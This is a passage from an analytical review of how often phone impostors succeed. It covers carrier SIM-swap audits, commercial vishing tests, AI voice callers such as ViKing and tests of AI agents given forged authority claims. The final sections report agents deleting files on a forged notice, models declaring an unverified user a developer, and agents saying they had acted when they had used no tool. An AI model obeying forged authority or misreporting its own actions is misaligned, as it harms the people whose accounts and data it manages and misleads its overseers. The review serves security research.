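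The test also included no genuine customers who had forgotten their details, so it can't show how often the carriers' procedures lead employees to wrongly refuse real customers. Such a customer would have sounded much like the assistants to an employee. US Mobile's seven refusals were correct, but the same refusal would have left a genuine customer without a working phone.

### What has changed since 2019

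Lee and colleagues told the carriers and their trade association about the results in July 2019. In January 2020, T-Mobile replied that it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers, which removed the challenge that all ten swaps at T-Mobile relied on. This was apparently the only improvement the carriers told the researchers about. Narayanan and Lee wrote in 2022 that only one of their five reports to carriers had led to fixes, and those were partial.

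The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed new rules in 2021 and adopted them in November 2023. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023) cites the Princeton researchers repeatedly and addresses most of the weaknesses they found. Carriers can no longer treat knowledge of recent payments or calls, account details or easily available biographical facts as secure authentication for a SIM change. This would have blocked the method used in all 30 swaps at the large carriers. The rules also cover resellers and prepaid accounts.

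The FCC's rules also require carriers to prevent staff who take calls from seeing protected account information until the customer has passed authentication, to leave no room for "a hint or a free pass". Hiding the account until then would probably also stop an employee from moving the number by mistake, but this depends on how each carrier builds its system. Carriers must also train their staff, notify the customer before making any SIM change, and offer a free lock that blocks such changes.

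The FCC required only that carriers have a reasonable procedure for callers who fail a challenge, and did not say what it should be. T-Mobile had argued that customers commonly lose or forget their details. The FCC rejected a compulsory 24-hour delay after failed attempts, which Lee and colleagues had suggested as one option, because it could leave genuine customers without service. It also considered requiring two employees to approve every swap, but decided that this would burden too many legitimate requests.

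Most of the rules were due to apply from 8 July 2024. That month the FCC partially waived the deadlines after trade associations asked for more time, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024). Commsrisk attributes the delay to slow government review of the rules' paperwork requirements.

T-Mobile says that successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*, published in November 2026. The carrier partly credits identity checks and account locks. A fall that large suggests that the attack has become much harder, but the figure comes from the company's internal data and counts only successes, so some of the decline could reflect criminals trying less often. It also doesn't show how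 staff would respond to the Princeton script today.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 50 calls, at these carriers or any others, though Narayanan and Lee put the work at only 40 hours. They called for similar audits of banks, credit card companies, government services and hospitals, but noted that banks are harder to test because researchers need accounts there. They also complained that leading security conferences rarely accept this kind of research.

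The records that the FCC requires carriers to keep can't show what share of impostors their staff turn away. Carriers must count all SIM change requests, how many succeed and fail, and how many of the successful ones turn out to be fraudulent. But the count of failed requests combines criminals with customers who forgot their PIN. Carriers must keep the figures for at least three years and give them to the FCC if it asks, but they don't have to report them regularly or submit to audits.

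## Commercial vishing tests and industry surveys

Companies pay security firms to test whether an impostor could fool their staff by phone. These firms make many thousands of calls, compared with the Princeton researchers' 50. The published success rates from these tests range from about 2% to 100%. Industry surveys include other percentages, such as the share of companies that criminals have called, and people often mistake these for success rates.

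### How a paid test runs

Before the calls begin, the client and the testers agree on the goals, the schedule and what the callers may do. Secureworks testers may use a standard pretext or write one for the client, and they may spoof a phone number to make it more convincing. A test of up to 20 people uses at most two pretexts and a test of up to 50 uses at most three, with one pretext per person. The testers try to reach each person at most three times. The client then gets the pass/fail percentage and an account of each conversation, with names and times.

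These tests are too small to show which pretext works best. A test that splits 50 people among three pretexts has about 17 people for each. One pretext might work on six of 17 people and another on ten of 17, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two were equally effective.

Citadelo's *How a Phishing Attack Tricked 40% of Employees* (2025) describes one such test. The client supplied a list of 50 employees. Citadelo's testers researched them online, then called as IT support from what looked like an internal number. During the call, they also sent an email from a forged address to support their story. Of the 50 employees, 36% ran a potentially dangerous command on their computers (interval 24% to 50%), although the company had previously trained its staff. This is fairly close to the 46% of unwarned academics who installed a program at Twente. It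 is unclear how many of the 50 answered the phone, so the rate among those who did may be higher. The "40%" in the title is apparently the same result rounded up.

Some firms automate the calls. The security-training company Keepnet sells both automated simulations and live assessments, in which its social engineers talk to employees using pretexts the client has approved.

Criminals don't need such approval, and they change their stories. Keepnet's *What Is Vishing?* (2026) describes a pretext that Google's threat researchers reported in August 2026. The caller poses as internal IT, rings the employee's personal mobile and asks them to set up a passkey, a login method that resists fake websites. The employee then enters their details on a lookalike page, and the criminals pass those details to the real site during the call. A company that tests its staff only with stories about fraudulent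 payments won't learn whether they would fall for this.

### More than 100,000 calls

Social-Engineer, which also ran the early DEF CON contests, has the largest known collection of test calls. Its first *State of Vishing Report*, in 2023, covered more than 88,000 calls, and the company added 16,500 for the 2024 edition. The 2024 edition appears to be the latest, because Social-Engineer's *Previous Years State of Vishing Reports* lists only the 2023 report.

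The firm sends the report to people who fill in a form. Its public announcements give the number of calls, but no compromise rate, no definition of a compromise and no breakdown by year, job or pretext. Most people who cite the dataset can therefore check only that it covers a large number of calls.

Even that number is hard to interpret. Social-Engineer (2023) said in a press release that its dataset held over 100,000 calls, a year before the extra 16,500. The firm may have left some calls out of its analysis. The firm also described the 16,500 as calls "completed" in the previous twelve months, and in its 2018 figures a completed call was one that somebody answered. If the 88,000 were instead numbers dialled, and people answered as often as they did in 2018, there would have been only about 25,000 conversations.

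Voicemail could also distort the rate. Social-Engineer (2024) lists "Compromise Rates" and "Voicemail Compromise" as separate topics in its outline of a podcast about the 2024 edition. The second might mean that an employee returned a voicemail and gave the tester information. If the firm counted such cases as compromises but divided only by the number of live conversations, the rate would be too high.

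### Mondays and five o'clock

Chris Hadnagy and Cat Murdock presented the firm's most detailed public figures at the hacker conference DerbyCon in 2018, after three years of recording calls. Dark Reading reports a compromise ratio of 29% on Mondays and between 58% and 65% on the other weekdays. The ratio averaged 65% in the afternoon and peaked at 5 p.m.

Dark Reading doesn't state the denominator for the 65% afternoon figure, but it is almost certainly completed calls. On Mondays, 29% of calls succeeded and 70% ended in a "shutdown", where the caller failed to get the minimum amount of data. These add up to 99%, so both must be shares of completed calls. The overall success ratio was 53%, so if half the completed calls took place in the afternoon, the morning ratio would have been about 41%.

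The Monday effect is smaller when measured per number dialled instead of per call answered. Employees who answered were less than half as likely to comply on Mondays, but people were also most likely to pick up that day, when 60% of calls went to voicemail. If the other 40% reached somebody, the callers got a compromise from about 12% of the numbers they dialled on Mondays and 16% on other days, so Monday would have been only slightly worse for a criminal with a list of numbers.

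Hadnagy suggested that people come back from the weekend refreshed and are worn down by Friday, but admitted he didn't know their reasons. Nobody assigned the calls to days or hours at random, so the pattern could also come from differences in clients, callers or pretexts. Keepnet's chief executive, Ucar (2026), observes in the article *2026 Verizon DBIR* that criminals' calls to help desks cluster around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when temporary staff may be covering the phones. That fits the 5 p.m. peak, but it is an impression of when criminals call and doesn't measure how often they succeed.

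The figures for particular requests and stories are less usable. Dark Reading reports that callers learned Social Security numbers "15.6% of the time". This can't be a share of all 20,144 calls, because it would exceed the total number of compromises. It could be a share of conversations, of compromises or of all the items collected, so the rate per conversation could be anywhere from 8% to 24%. Dark Reading also gives 76% for callers who posed as facilities staff and 74% for callers who claimed to be from a training department. It describes these as shares of callers who used each story, but they may be success rates.

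### 6.5% of employees or 70% of companies

Keepnet's *2024 Voice Phishing (Vishing) Response Report* (2024) defines success and the denominator more clearly. Keepnet made automated calls to 3,279 employees at 82 companies between January 2023 and January 2024, and counted each employee who shared sensitive information as a success for the caller. The success rate was 6.5%, with an interval of 5.7% to 7.4% if the employees are treated as independent.

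In its press release, Keepnet (2024) instead led with the statement that 70% of organisations share sensitive data on vishing calls. Both figures can be right, since one careless employee is enough to put a company among the 70%. In fact 70% is lower than one would expect. The test covered an average of 40 employees per company, and if each complied independently with a probability of 6.5%, the share of companies with at least one success would be

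$$1-(1-0.065)^{40}\approx 0.93$$

Either Keepnet called far fewer than 40 people at many of the companies, or the employees who complied were concentrated in some of them.

The commercial results are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | What counts as success | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Reading | Caller got a minimum amount of data | 5,690 conversations | 53% |
| Dark Reading | Caller got a minimum amount of data | 20,144 calls made | 15% |
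| Citadelo | Employee ran a dangerous command | 50 employees on the list | 36% |
| Keepnet | Employee shared sensitive information | 3,279 employees called | 6.5% |
| Verizon | Varies by campaign | Median of 35 phone and text campaigns | Close to 2% |

Social-Engineer's 53% is about eight times Keepnet's 6.5%, but much of the gap comes from their different denominators. With calls made as the denominator, the ratio falls to a little over two to one. This comparison is still rough because Social-Engineer may have called the same person more than once. Its callers were also trained people who could improvise, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

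Customer support had the highest rate of any department in Keepnet's test, at 11.5%, followed by IT at 7.1%. Keepnet links these rates to the departments' frequent contact with outsiders. A higher rate among support staff would count against the DEF CON contestants' advice to avoid them, but Keepnet gives no sample sizes for departments. If six of 52 customer support employees had complied, the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 23%, which includes the overall rate. The calls may also have used a story aimed at staff in general, which wouldn't test whether support staff would let an impostor into a customer's account.

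### Why 40% higher is not much higher

Verizon compared its median of close to 2% for phone and text campaigns with 1.4% for simulated phishing emails. It called the difference, about 0.6 percentage points, an increase of 40%. The email median comes from 8,395 campaigns, but the phone and text median comes from only 35, and Verizon warned readers about the small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the median of 35 campaigns runs from the 12th lowest result to the 24th lowest, which covers more than a third of the campaigns.

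The web page that introduces Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists "40% higher click rates" as one of four main takeaways but omits the warning. Ucar repeats the warning but still concludes that the median employee is roughly 40% more likely to fall for a vishing attempt than for an email, "all else equal". However, the median is across campaigns, not employees, some of the campaigns used text messages, and nothing suggests that the clients or the stories were equal.

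Keepnet supplied some of the data behind Verizon's figure, so the two sources are not fully independent. Their figures can still differ a good deal, because a few campaigns with very high success rates can raise an average without changing the median. If nine campaigns of equal size each had a success rate of 2% and a tenth had 47%, the median would be 2% and the average 6.5%.

### No usable rate for help desks

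There appears to be no public success rate, based on a usable count of attempts, for calls asking a help desk to reset a password or a login factor such as a code-generating app. This gap matters because these calls can do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 2023 breach at the casino company MGM Resorts began with a ten-minute call to the help desk and cost an estimated $100 million.

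Stephanie Carruthers described a perfect record to Kosinski but gave no count. She was talking about campaigns for clients, so "every single time" may mean that her team eventually succeeded at every company, not on every call. If half of all help-desk workers would refuse and the team could make five independent calls per client, it would succeed at about 97% of clients and have roughly a 73% chance of a perfect record over ten of them. Her claim is therefore compatible with a success rate per call of 50% or even less.

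Carruthers's team got past one client's check, a company code word that changed regularly, by tricking an employee into revealing it. She recommends combining several checks, such as having the employee's manager vouch for the employee and sending a one-time password to a device registered in advance. The password proves nothing if the caller can supply the device's number during the call. A reset rate would therefore depend heavily on the client's procedure, much as the SIM-swap results depended on the carrier's.

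Keepnet also runs live tests against help desks. In an announcement published by Help Net Security, the company describes help-desk staff who often sense that something is wrong but never start verification because the caller rushes them. The announcement doesn't include the number of calls or resets. Keepnet's 7.1% figure for IT departments is no substitute, because it measures how often IT staff shared information, and many of them may not have worked on a help desk.

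### Who gets tested and what gets published

None of these firms draws a random sample of companies. Keepnet's 82 companies all consented to take part. A company that buys a vishing test may take security unusually seriously, and so have staff who should do better than average, or it may have just suffered an attack. Keepnet also reports that legal and compliance problems often block such tests, so companies with cautious lawyers are probably under-represented. The client also chooses which employees to test, and can leave out its executives or include only a department it is worried about.

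Repeat clients can also skew the results. Social-Engineer's *Managed Services* offers monthly reports and pairs the calls with its "Instant Vishing Education Service". If this training works, the firm's overall compliance rate will fall as trained staff make up more of its calls. For example, if untrained staff comply 50% of the time and trained staff 20%, the overall rate falls from 44% to 26% as trained staff go from a fifth of the calls to four fifths, even though neither group's rate has changed. A published yearly rate could therefore improve even if employees at untested companies were as likely to comply as before.

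Sellers also choose which results to publish. They can use a high failure rate to persuade customers that they need a test, and a low rate after training to show that the product works. Keepnet makes both points in its press release, where it also promises to cut high-risk behaviour by up to 90%. Citadelo could publish its case study only because the client allowed it, and clients may be less willing when the result is embarrassing. But a test in which nobody complied would make poor advertising. It is hard to know whether these pressures raise or lower the published average.

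Some figures measure how the calling service performed, not how staff responded. Keepnet reports that its voice campaigns between January and mid-August 2026 had a connection rate of 97.9% over 1,799 call attempts, but publishes no compromise rate alongside it. The connection rate probably counts calls that the phone network put through, perhaps including those that went to voicemail. An answer rate that high would be remarkable, because Social-Engineer's callers reached somebody on only 28% of calls. In a 2023 survey by the voice-security company Mutare, described by The Fast Mode, 24% of people did not answer their business phone at all.

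### Being targeted and being fooled

Mutare is also the source of a widely quoted 47% figure. Sjouwerman (2022), in *Nearly Half of Organizations Have Experienced Vishing*, presents it as the share of organisations that experienced vishing in the past year. SecureLogix's *Nearly half of organizations experienced a vishing or social engineering attack* words it more broadly, so that version might include companies that had received only a fraudulent email.

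On either reading, 47% is the share of organisations that noticed an attack. It would include an organisation where every employee hung up, but not one where an employee gave away a password and never realised it. Attacks are hard to notice here because 38% of respondents said their organisations collected no data on unwanted calls.

The security company CrowdStrike found that vishing rose by 442% between the first and second halves of 2024 (Alger, 2025, *Vishing attacks increased by 442% in the second half of 2024*). Kosinski shortens this to an increase of 442% "in 2024", which omits that the figure compares two halves of the same year. In the campaigns CrowdStrike tracked, callers mostly posed as IT support, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

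A rise of 442% means that for every 100 cases in the first half there were 542 in the second. Criminals may have made more calls, more of their calls may have worked, or CrowdStrike may have become better at detecting them. The growth rate doesn't show which of these caused the rise, and the success rate per call could even have fallen. Growth also hasn't continued at that pace everywhere. *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, gives a 20% increase from the first to the second quarter of 2026. Its figure is based on a different company's data, so it doesn't extend CrowdStrike's series.

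Such numbers easily change meaning as people pass them on. In *Vishing: Why Is the Human Voice More Effective Than Malware?*, written for Masaryk University in Czechia, Brejcha (2025) gives "up to 70%" as the share of organisations that criminals have targeted, with an average annual loss of $14 million. Keepnet's press release has the same two numbers, but there 70% is the share of companies whose staff shared data in a test. Brejcha also gives skilled criminal groups a success rate of up to 77%. That figure is hard to assess without knowing who counted the attempts, because criminals do not publish their failures.

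### Twelve people and a tablet

*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (Omer and Pöhn, August 2026) reported a vishing success rate of 6.6%, almost the same as Keepnet's 6.5%, but its participants never received a phone call. Twelve people recruited in Munich viewed simulated attacks on a tablet in a laboratory. For the vishing attacks, they heard five recordings of a synthetic voice and answered yes or no after each one when asked if they would respond.

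Twelve people each answered for five recordings, and four of the 60 answers were yes. Those four could have come from one person or from as many as four, so the share of participants who would have responded to at least one recording is between 8% and 33%. One of the 12 said yes to the recording that relied on authority, in which a company's chief financial officer made an urgent request. The interval for that result is 1% to 35%.

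The recordings were also at a disadvantage because Omer and Pöhn used the same content in every format, to compare different kinds of attack fairly. The financial officer asked participants to open an attached report, which makes sense in an email but is odd in a voice message, and participants objected that it should have come by email. A live caller would choose a request that suits a conversation and could answer the objection. With the same stories, participants said yes to 53% of personalised phishing emails and 48% of generic ones. Email therefore worked at least seven times as often as the phone in Munich, whereas in Verizon's campaigns the phone and text messages did slightly better than email.

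Participants were also predicting what they would do, with no caller waiting for an answer, and the nurses who made such predictions for Hofling's team greatly underestimated compliance. On the other hand, participants could say yes without consequence, and a person who would respond to a call might still refuse to give away information.

Omer and Pöhn suggest that vishing did badly because people now get so many fraudulent calls that they have learned to distrust them. This is plausible, and one participant said they generally don't trust phone calls. But questioning 12 people once can't show a change over time. Roughly half of them were also around 22 or younger, so their phone habits may differ from the average employee's.

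## AI voices calling people

Every success rate from live calls partly reflects the callers' skill, which varied widely at DEF CON. Recorded messages like those at Arizona State are the same for everyone, but they can't answer questions or objections.

Researchers can give an AI caller, in which a language model chooses the words and a synthetic voice speaks them, the same goal, story and manner for hundreds of calls, and it can still respond to whatever people say. They could later have the same caller phone an AI agent, which would be fairer than comparing the agent's score with a rate from a consultant's calls. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) already tests eleven voice agents on the same set of hostile phone scenarios.

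Results from a single automated caller may still understate what a skilled person could achieve. In *Aegis* (2026), another test of voice agents, human speakers did better than a synthetic voice in attacks on identity checks. Only three people took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

### A secretary for fifteen minutes

In the most informative experiment with an AI caller, a system called ViKing phoned 240 people. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The published version is *Sounds Vishy* (2025).

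The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They accepted only people whose first language was English and who had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. They paid £12 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes. Of the 1,099 people who began, 298 finished, and the researchers kept 240 of them, 60 for each of four versions of the experiment. They rejected 20 people who let an answering machine take the call, so the success rates cover only people who answered the call. Participants also had to provide their phone number, which may have put off the most cautious people.

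Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, Innovatech Solutions, whose job was to take outside calls and help the callers. A web page showed them information they could refer to throughout. Some of it was public, such as the company's address and annual revenue. Some was sensitive, including the chief executive's direct phone number and the secretary's own password and Social Security number.

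Everyone got three calls in random order. A courier and a possible business partner asked only for public information. The third caller used one of three pretexts:

- the head of a partner company, who urgently needed the chief executive's direct number
- an IT support specialist, who needed the secretary's username and password for a security update
- a human resources employee, who needed the secretary's Social Security number for an audit of staff records

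An attack succeeded if the participant revealed the item. Participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one of them was hostile.

### Four sets of instructions

The experiment ran in four waves, with increasingly explicit instructions about confidentiality. Some participants refused the hostile caller outright. Others deferred, typically by saying they weren't authorised and offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

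| Wave | Instructions | Disclosed, of 60 | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act professionally | 46 | 77% | 65% to 86% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Also, secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 58% | 46% to 70% | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | Also, examples such as direct phone numbers, passwords and Social Security numbers | 23 | 38% | 27% to 51% | 25 | 11 |
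| 4 | New video: the company has suffered phone attacks and staff must protect its information | 20 | 33% | 23% to 46% | 25 | 15 |

The other seven attacks failed because of software faults or because participants deliberately gave wrong answers.

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) disclosed the item. A chi-squared test on the four waves gives 28.43, with a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for the decline. Figueiredo and colleagues also estimated the trend with a logistic regression, which models the odds of disclosure, meaning the number of people who disclosed divided by the number who didn't. The coefficient was −0.642 per wave, so each step multiplied the odds by

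$$e^{-0.642}\approx 0.53$$

On average, each new set of instructions roughly halved the odds of disclosure, but the last one only reduced disclosures from 23 to 20, which could easily be chance. A third of participants still disclosed the information after learning that the company had been attacked by phone.

The researchers ran the waves one after another instead of randomly assigning people to them. Each wave therefore had different people on different days, which could explain a small change between neighbouring waves but is unlikely to explain a fall from 77% to 33%.

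### Naming what is confidential

The researchers' breakdown of failed attacks also gives the number of disclosures for each item. Twenty people per wave got each request:

| Item requested | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's direct number | 18 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Username and password | 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Social Security number | 14 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The general rule in wave 2 reduced disclosures of logins and Social Security numbers from 28 to 18, but hardly affected disclosures of the chief executive's phone number. Participants probably knew a password was sensitive but didn't think of a phone number that way. When the wave 3 instructions named direct phone numbers, disclosures of the chief executive's number fell from 17 to eight. Total disclosures fell by 12 in that wave, and the phone number accounted for nine of those.

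This pattern is plausible but not certain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the drop from 17 to eight, but that drop is the largest of nine steps in the table, and correcting for all nine raises the p-value to about 0.07. ViKing also often interrupted people who were spelling something out, and the login attacks failed significantly more often when this happened. Some of those failures may therefore have happened because the software interrupted participants, not because they were cautious.

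The examples may also have changed how people turned the caller away. In wave 2, deferrals outnumbered refusals by 16 to 5, perhaps because a vague rule left people unsure, so they passed the decision to somebody else. In wave 3, refusals outnumbered deferrals by 25 to 11. Deferring is a small inconvenience to a genuine caller, and in this experiment it stopped the attack because ViKing hung up. A more persistent caller might have accepted the transfer and tried again with the next person.

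Stricter instructions also led to false refusals. In the later waves, some participants refused to give the harmless callers public information, or sent them to another employee. The IRS audits and the SIM-swap calls could not measure false refusals. ViKing could have measured them well, since two thirds of its calls were harmless, but Figueiredo and colleagues did not publish a count.

### People as a stand-in for an agent

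The company that runs an AI agent usually gives it written instructions, and can change them without changing anything else. The four waves are the closest human counterpart to such a change. In one way, the participants resembled an agent more than real employees would, because they knew Innovatech only from a short video and some web pages, and had no colleagues to ask or habits from years in the job.

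But the participants also had no real employer or customer to protect. A real secretary might lose her job for giving away the boss's number, or get into trouble for offending the boss's business partner. The participants earned about £3 for a session in which all the secrets were invented. That could have made them careless, or led them to think that being helpful was the whole task. One participant, who worked for an IT company, wrote that its staff never give out the chief executive's direct number. This person had still given out the number of Innovatech's chief executive, and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing."

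The later waves may have had the opposite bias. Participants watched a video about phone attacks and then received three phone calls almost immediately, which made the purpose of the experiment nearly obvious. A secretary who had read the same warning in a staff handbook months earlier would probably be less alert. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a written policy helps in an ordinary job.

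None of the four sets of instructions, as Figueiredo and colleagues describe them, included an authentication challenge. The waves therefore measure the effect of telling people to be discreet, not of giving them a procedure to follow. The trend is good evidence that explicit instructions reduce disclosure, but the 33% in the last wave is a poor estimate of how often a well-instructed employee would disclose information. The researchers also warn against extrapolating directly from role-play to real workplaces.

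### Noticing the machine

After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers were AI and asked whether they had suspected it. About 82% said they had recognised it immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, and some people may have noticed only after the hostile call. If the figure is right, recognising the AI didn't protect people very well. Even if all 43 people who hadn't noticed disclosed the item, 81 of the 197 who had noticed (41%) must have disclosed it too.

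Human callers at DEF CON got a similar result in 2025. The judges asked them to imitate a bot and to say at the start that the call was automated. Wintermeyer found that this worked surprisingly well. Many of the people they called asked no critical questions, and some gave commands to the supposed bot, such as "Please repeat".

ViKing's mistakes could give people a better reason to refuse. It once introduced itself with the participant's own name, and the attack failed. In another call, a participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, and hung up after it invented one. Automated calls are also not perfectly uniform, because the model words each one afresh and can make different mistakes. ViKing ran on a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But researchers who want to compare results across years would have to keep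 using the old model, because a new one would be a different caller.

The successful attacks averaged 92 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for all attacks. Longer calls may give people more chances to become suspicious, as Figueiredo and colleagues suggest, but ViKing was also instructed to end the call once it had the information, which would make successful calls shorter anyway.

### The John Henry match

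The ViKing study had no human callers for comparison because the researchers couldn't spare people to make hundreds of calls. In August 2024, DEF CON's John Henry Competition compared human and AI callers directly. JC and Stephanie Carruthers, who run the vishing contest, competed against bots built by Perry Carpenter, a cybersecurity author, and Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer. Each side had 22 minutes to phone real companies.

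Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, gives the result:

| Caller | Objectives | Points | Points per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 12 | 1,500 | 125 |
| AI bots | 17 | 1,450 | 85 |

The humans won because their pretext got them several valuable flags at the start. The bots worked up from easier questions and collected more flags in total. If every flag had been worth the same, the bots would have won comfortably.

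Neither margin shows which side was better. If both sides were equally likely to obtain each of the 29 objectives, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would occur with probability

$$2\sum_{i=17}^{29}\binom{29}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{29}\approx 0.46$$

Even this overstates the match's value as evidence, because it treats the objectives as independent. One talkative employee can supply several in a row, so the result may depend on who answered the phone. It is also unclear whether both sides called the same company. The organisers said on DeleteMe's podcast *This Week on What the Hack* that they never record the calls, so nobody can score the match again.

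Carpenter concluded that an AI caller can "definitely" perform at the level of an experienced social engineer. But Carpenter co-built the bots and is an executive at a company that sells security training, so isn't a neutral judge. Stephanie Carruthers's opinion carries more weight because she competed against the bots. She told Kosinski that she had expected an easy win, and that the bot did "fantastic", changing its voice and tactics between calls and persuading people to visit websites. Her team was stronger than an average opponent, although McKay reports that the pair had not competed in the booth for almost 11 years.

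Carpenter also wrote that the people who answered had no idea they were talking to a machine. They showed no hesitation, but apparently nobody asked them afterwards whether they had noticed. ViKing's participants also often carried on with the call, even though most of them later said they had known it was a machine.

### The Battle of the Bots

In 2025 the organisers replaced the match with a contest between AI callers, the Battle of the Bots. Five teams each got a target company and a list of objectives with point values. Their bots made live calls to real employees. Team members sat in the soundproof booth, where they could monitor and manage the bots but not speak during a call.

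The security company DirectDefense won. According to its *Hacking the Human Voice*, one of the company's bots persuaded somebody to open a web address and read back an error code. The company gives no scores or call count, so a success rate can't be calculated. The judges, who included Carpenter and Stephanie Carruthers, also gave credit for technical innovation and creativity, so the winner was not necessarily the bot that got the most from the people it called.

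Wintermeyer, who watched the contest, reports that replies often took several seconds, some bots kept repeating the same question, and one insulted the person it had called. DirectDefense reports response times under 0.8 seconds for its own system. It is hard to give a general success rate for AI callers when bots in one contest differ this much.

### Real staff and AI callers

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with AI voices. In it, 4,100 US adults judged recordings or transcripts of scam calls, but no company staff were called. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the figure reached 36% for a story about a relative in distress. These are predictions by members of the public, and counting people who only "might" comply makes the rates higher.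 The voice ratings are more useful for a baseline. The best AI voices got ratings comparable to those of human voices, which suggests that an AI caller could replace a human one without its voice putting people off.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a success rate for conversational AI callers phoning a company's own staff. The closest figure is Keepnet's 6.5% for automated calls, but it is unclear how well the automated system could hold a conversation. Figueiredo and colleagues proposed trying ViKing in a company's security training.

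A proper test of caller ID would need 1,100 calls per version. ViKing's attack calls cost about 39 cents each, so each version would cost roughly $430. Getting permission is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost, as it often is for ordinary vishing tests.

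## Tests of AI agents given forged claims of authority

Martin from IT could tell an AI agent that resets passwords the same story he told the bookkeeper. Researchers have tested dozens of language models with forged claims like his, and the results range from no compliance in more than 2,400 trials to compliance in every trial. As in the tests on people, the results vary partly because testers counted different things as a success. The rest of the variation depends on the model, the agent's instructions and how the claim reached the agent.

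### Belief, authentication and action

If Martin tells the agent that the head of IT has cleared him to repair the bookkeeper's account, the agent might reply that it believes him. It might treat him as authenticated, for example by saving a note that he is a verified member of IT. Or it might carry out the protected action and reset the password. Any of these can happen without the others. An agent that calls Martin verified may still be unable to reset the password because the account system requires a code. An agent can also reset the password while expressing doubts about him, much as some IRS employees changed their passwords after failing to find the caller in the address book.

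A test that scores only what an agent says can be badly wrong. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that manage a person's money and messages, found that agents sometimes said they had called the police when they had used no tool to do so. An agent can likewise say it has frozen a bank card but leave the card active.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) corrects an inflated detection rate. Leong gave agents a forged notice ordering them to delete files, and asked them to analyse it before acting. The original scoring only searched the responses for certain phrases, so it counted sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as detections. It recorded GPT-4.1-mini as detecting the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleting the files in 99.3%, suggesting that the model usually recognised the forgery but obeyed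 anyway.

When Leong repeated the test in October 2026, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials. Two other models judged the responses without knowing the scores and found that at most one of the 150 treated the notice as fabricated. GPT-4.1-mini had apparently examined the notice, found it plausible and complied. In a larger set of trials on ten models, models told to analyse the notice deleted the files 509 times. Both judges found that the model had stated doubt but complied anyway in only 25 of those cases (5%).

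### A quiz that the model wrote itself

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested whether chat assistants would accept a user as one of their developers. All five assistants rejected the claim at first. Abbas and Xu then asked each assistant to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

| Model | Bare claim | Own test | Verdict on identity |
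|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rejected | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Wrote questions | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Wrote questions | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Wrote questions | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Wrote questions | Accepted |

Claude declined because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT treated the answers as evidence of knowledge that many people besides its developers could have. Qwen and Mistral asked about supposedly private matters such as training data and internal tools, found the answers convincing and declared the user verified, although neither had any staff records. The mobile carriers' challenges were weak, but their employees could compare a caller's answer with the customer's account.

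These results show that a model can authenticate someone this way, but they don't give a success rate. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model without the number of trials, and they don't say which versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used. If each outcome came from a single conversation, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 21% by the Wilson formula.

It also found no change in what the user could do. Qwen and Mistral said no when asked whether the verdict brought new permissions. Their answers are fairly weak evidence, because neither had a protected account or tool it could have misused. Llama went further and claimed to see its hidden settings, but it refused requests for server names and passwords. Some of the settings it described didn't match the computer it was running on, so it had probably made them up.

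A false verdict could still do harm if a company's software saved "verified" in the agent's notes and another program later relied on it. Abbas and Xu describe this risk but did not test it. The nurses in Santa Monica who gave the insulin made a similar mistake when they trusted an order because a colleague had written it down.

An agent can also refuse a request on the basis of an equally poor check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that correctly refused to comply with a manipulative email. To confirm their suspicion, they messaged the account of the person concerned on Discord, a chat service, although an attacker might have taken over that very account. They also never seriously considered that the email could be genuine. Both agents would score perfectly if a test counted only successful attacks, but the same reasoning could fail against an impostor who controlled the account,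 or lead them to turn away its real owner.

### A forged notice in the agent's memory

The largest published test of forged authority involved no caller. Leong gave each agent access to a set of files and a memory, a store of saved notes that the agent consults before acting. One note was an instruction to preserve a folder. Another was an order to delete that folder, forged to look like an official notice. The test is therefore more like a false entry in a customer's account notes than a phone call.

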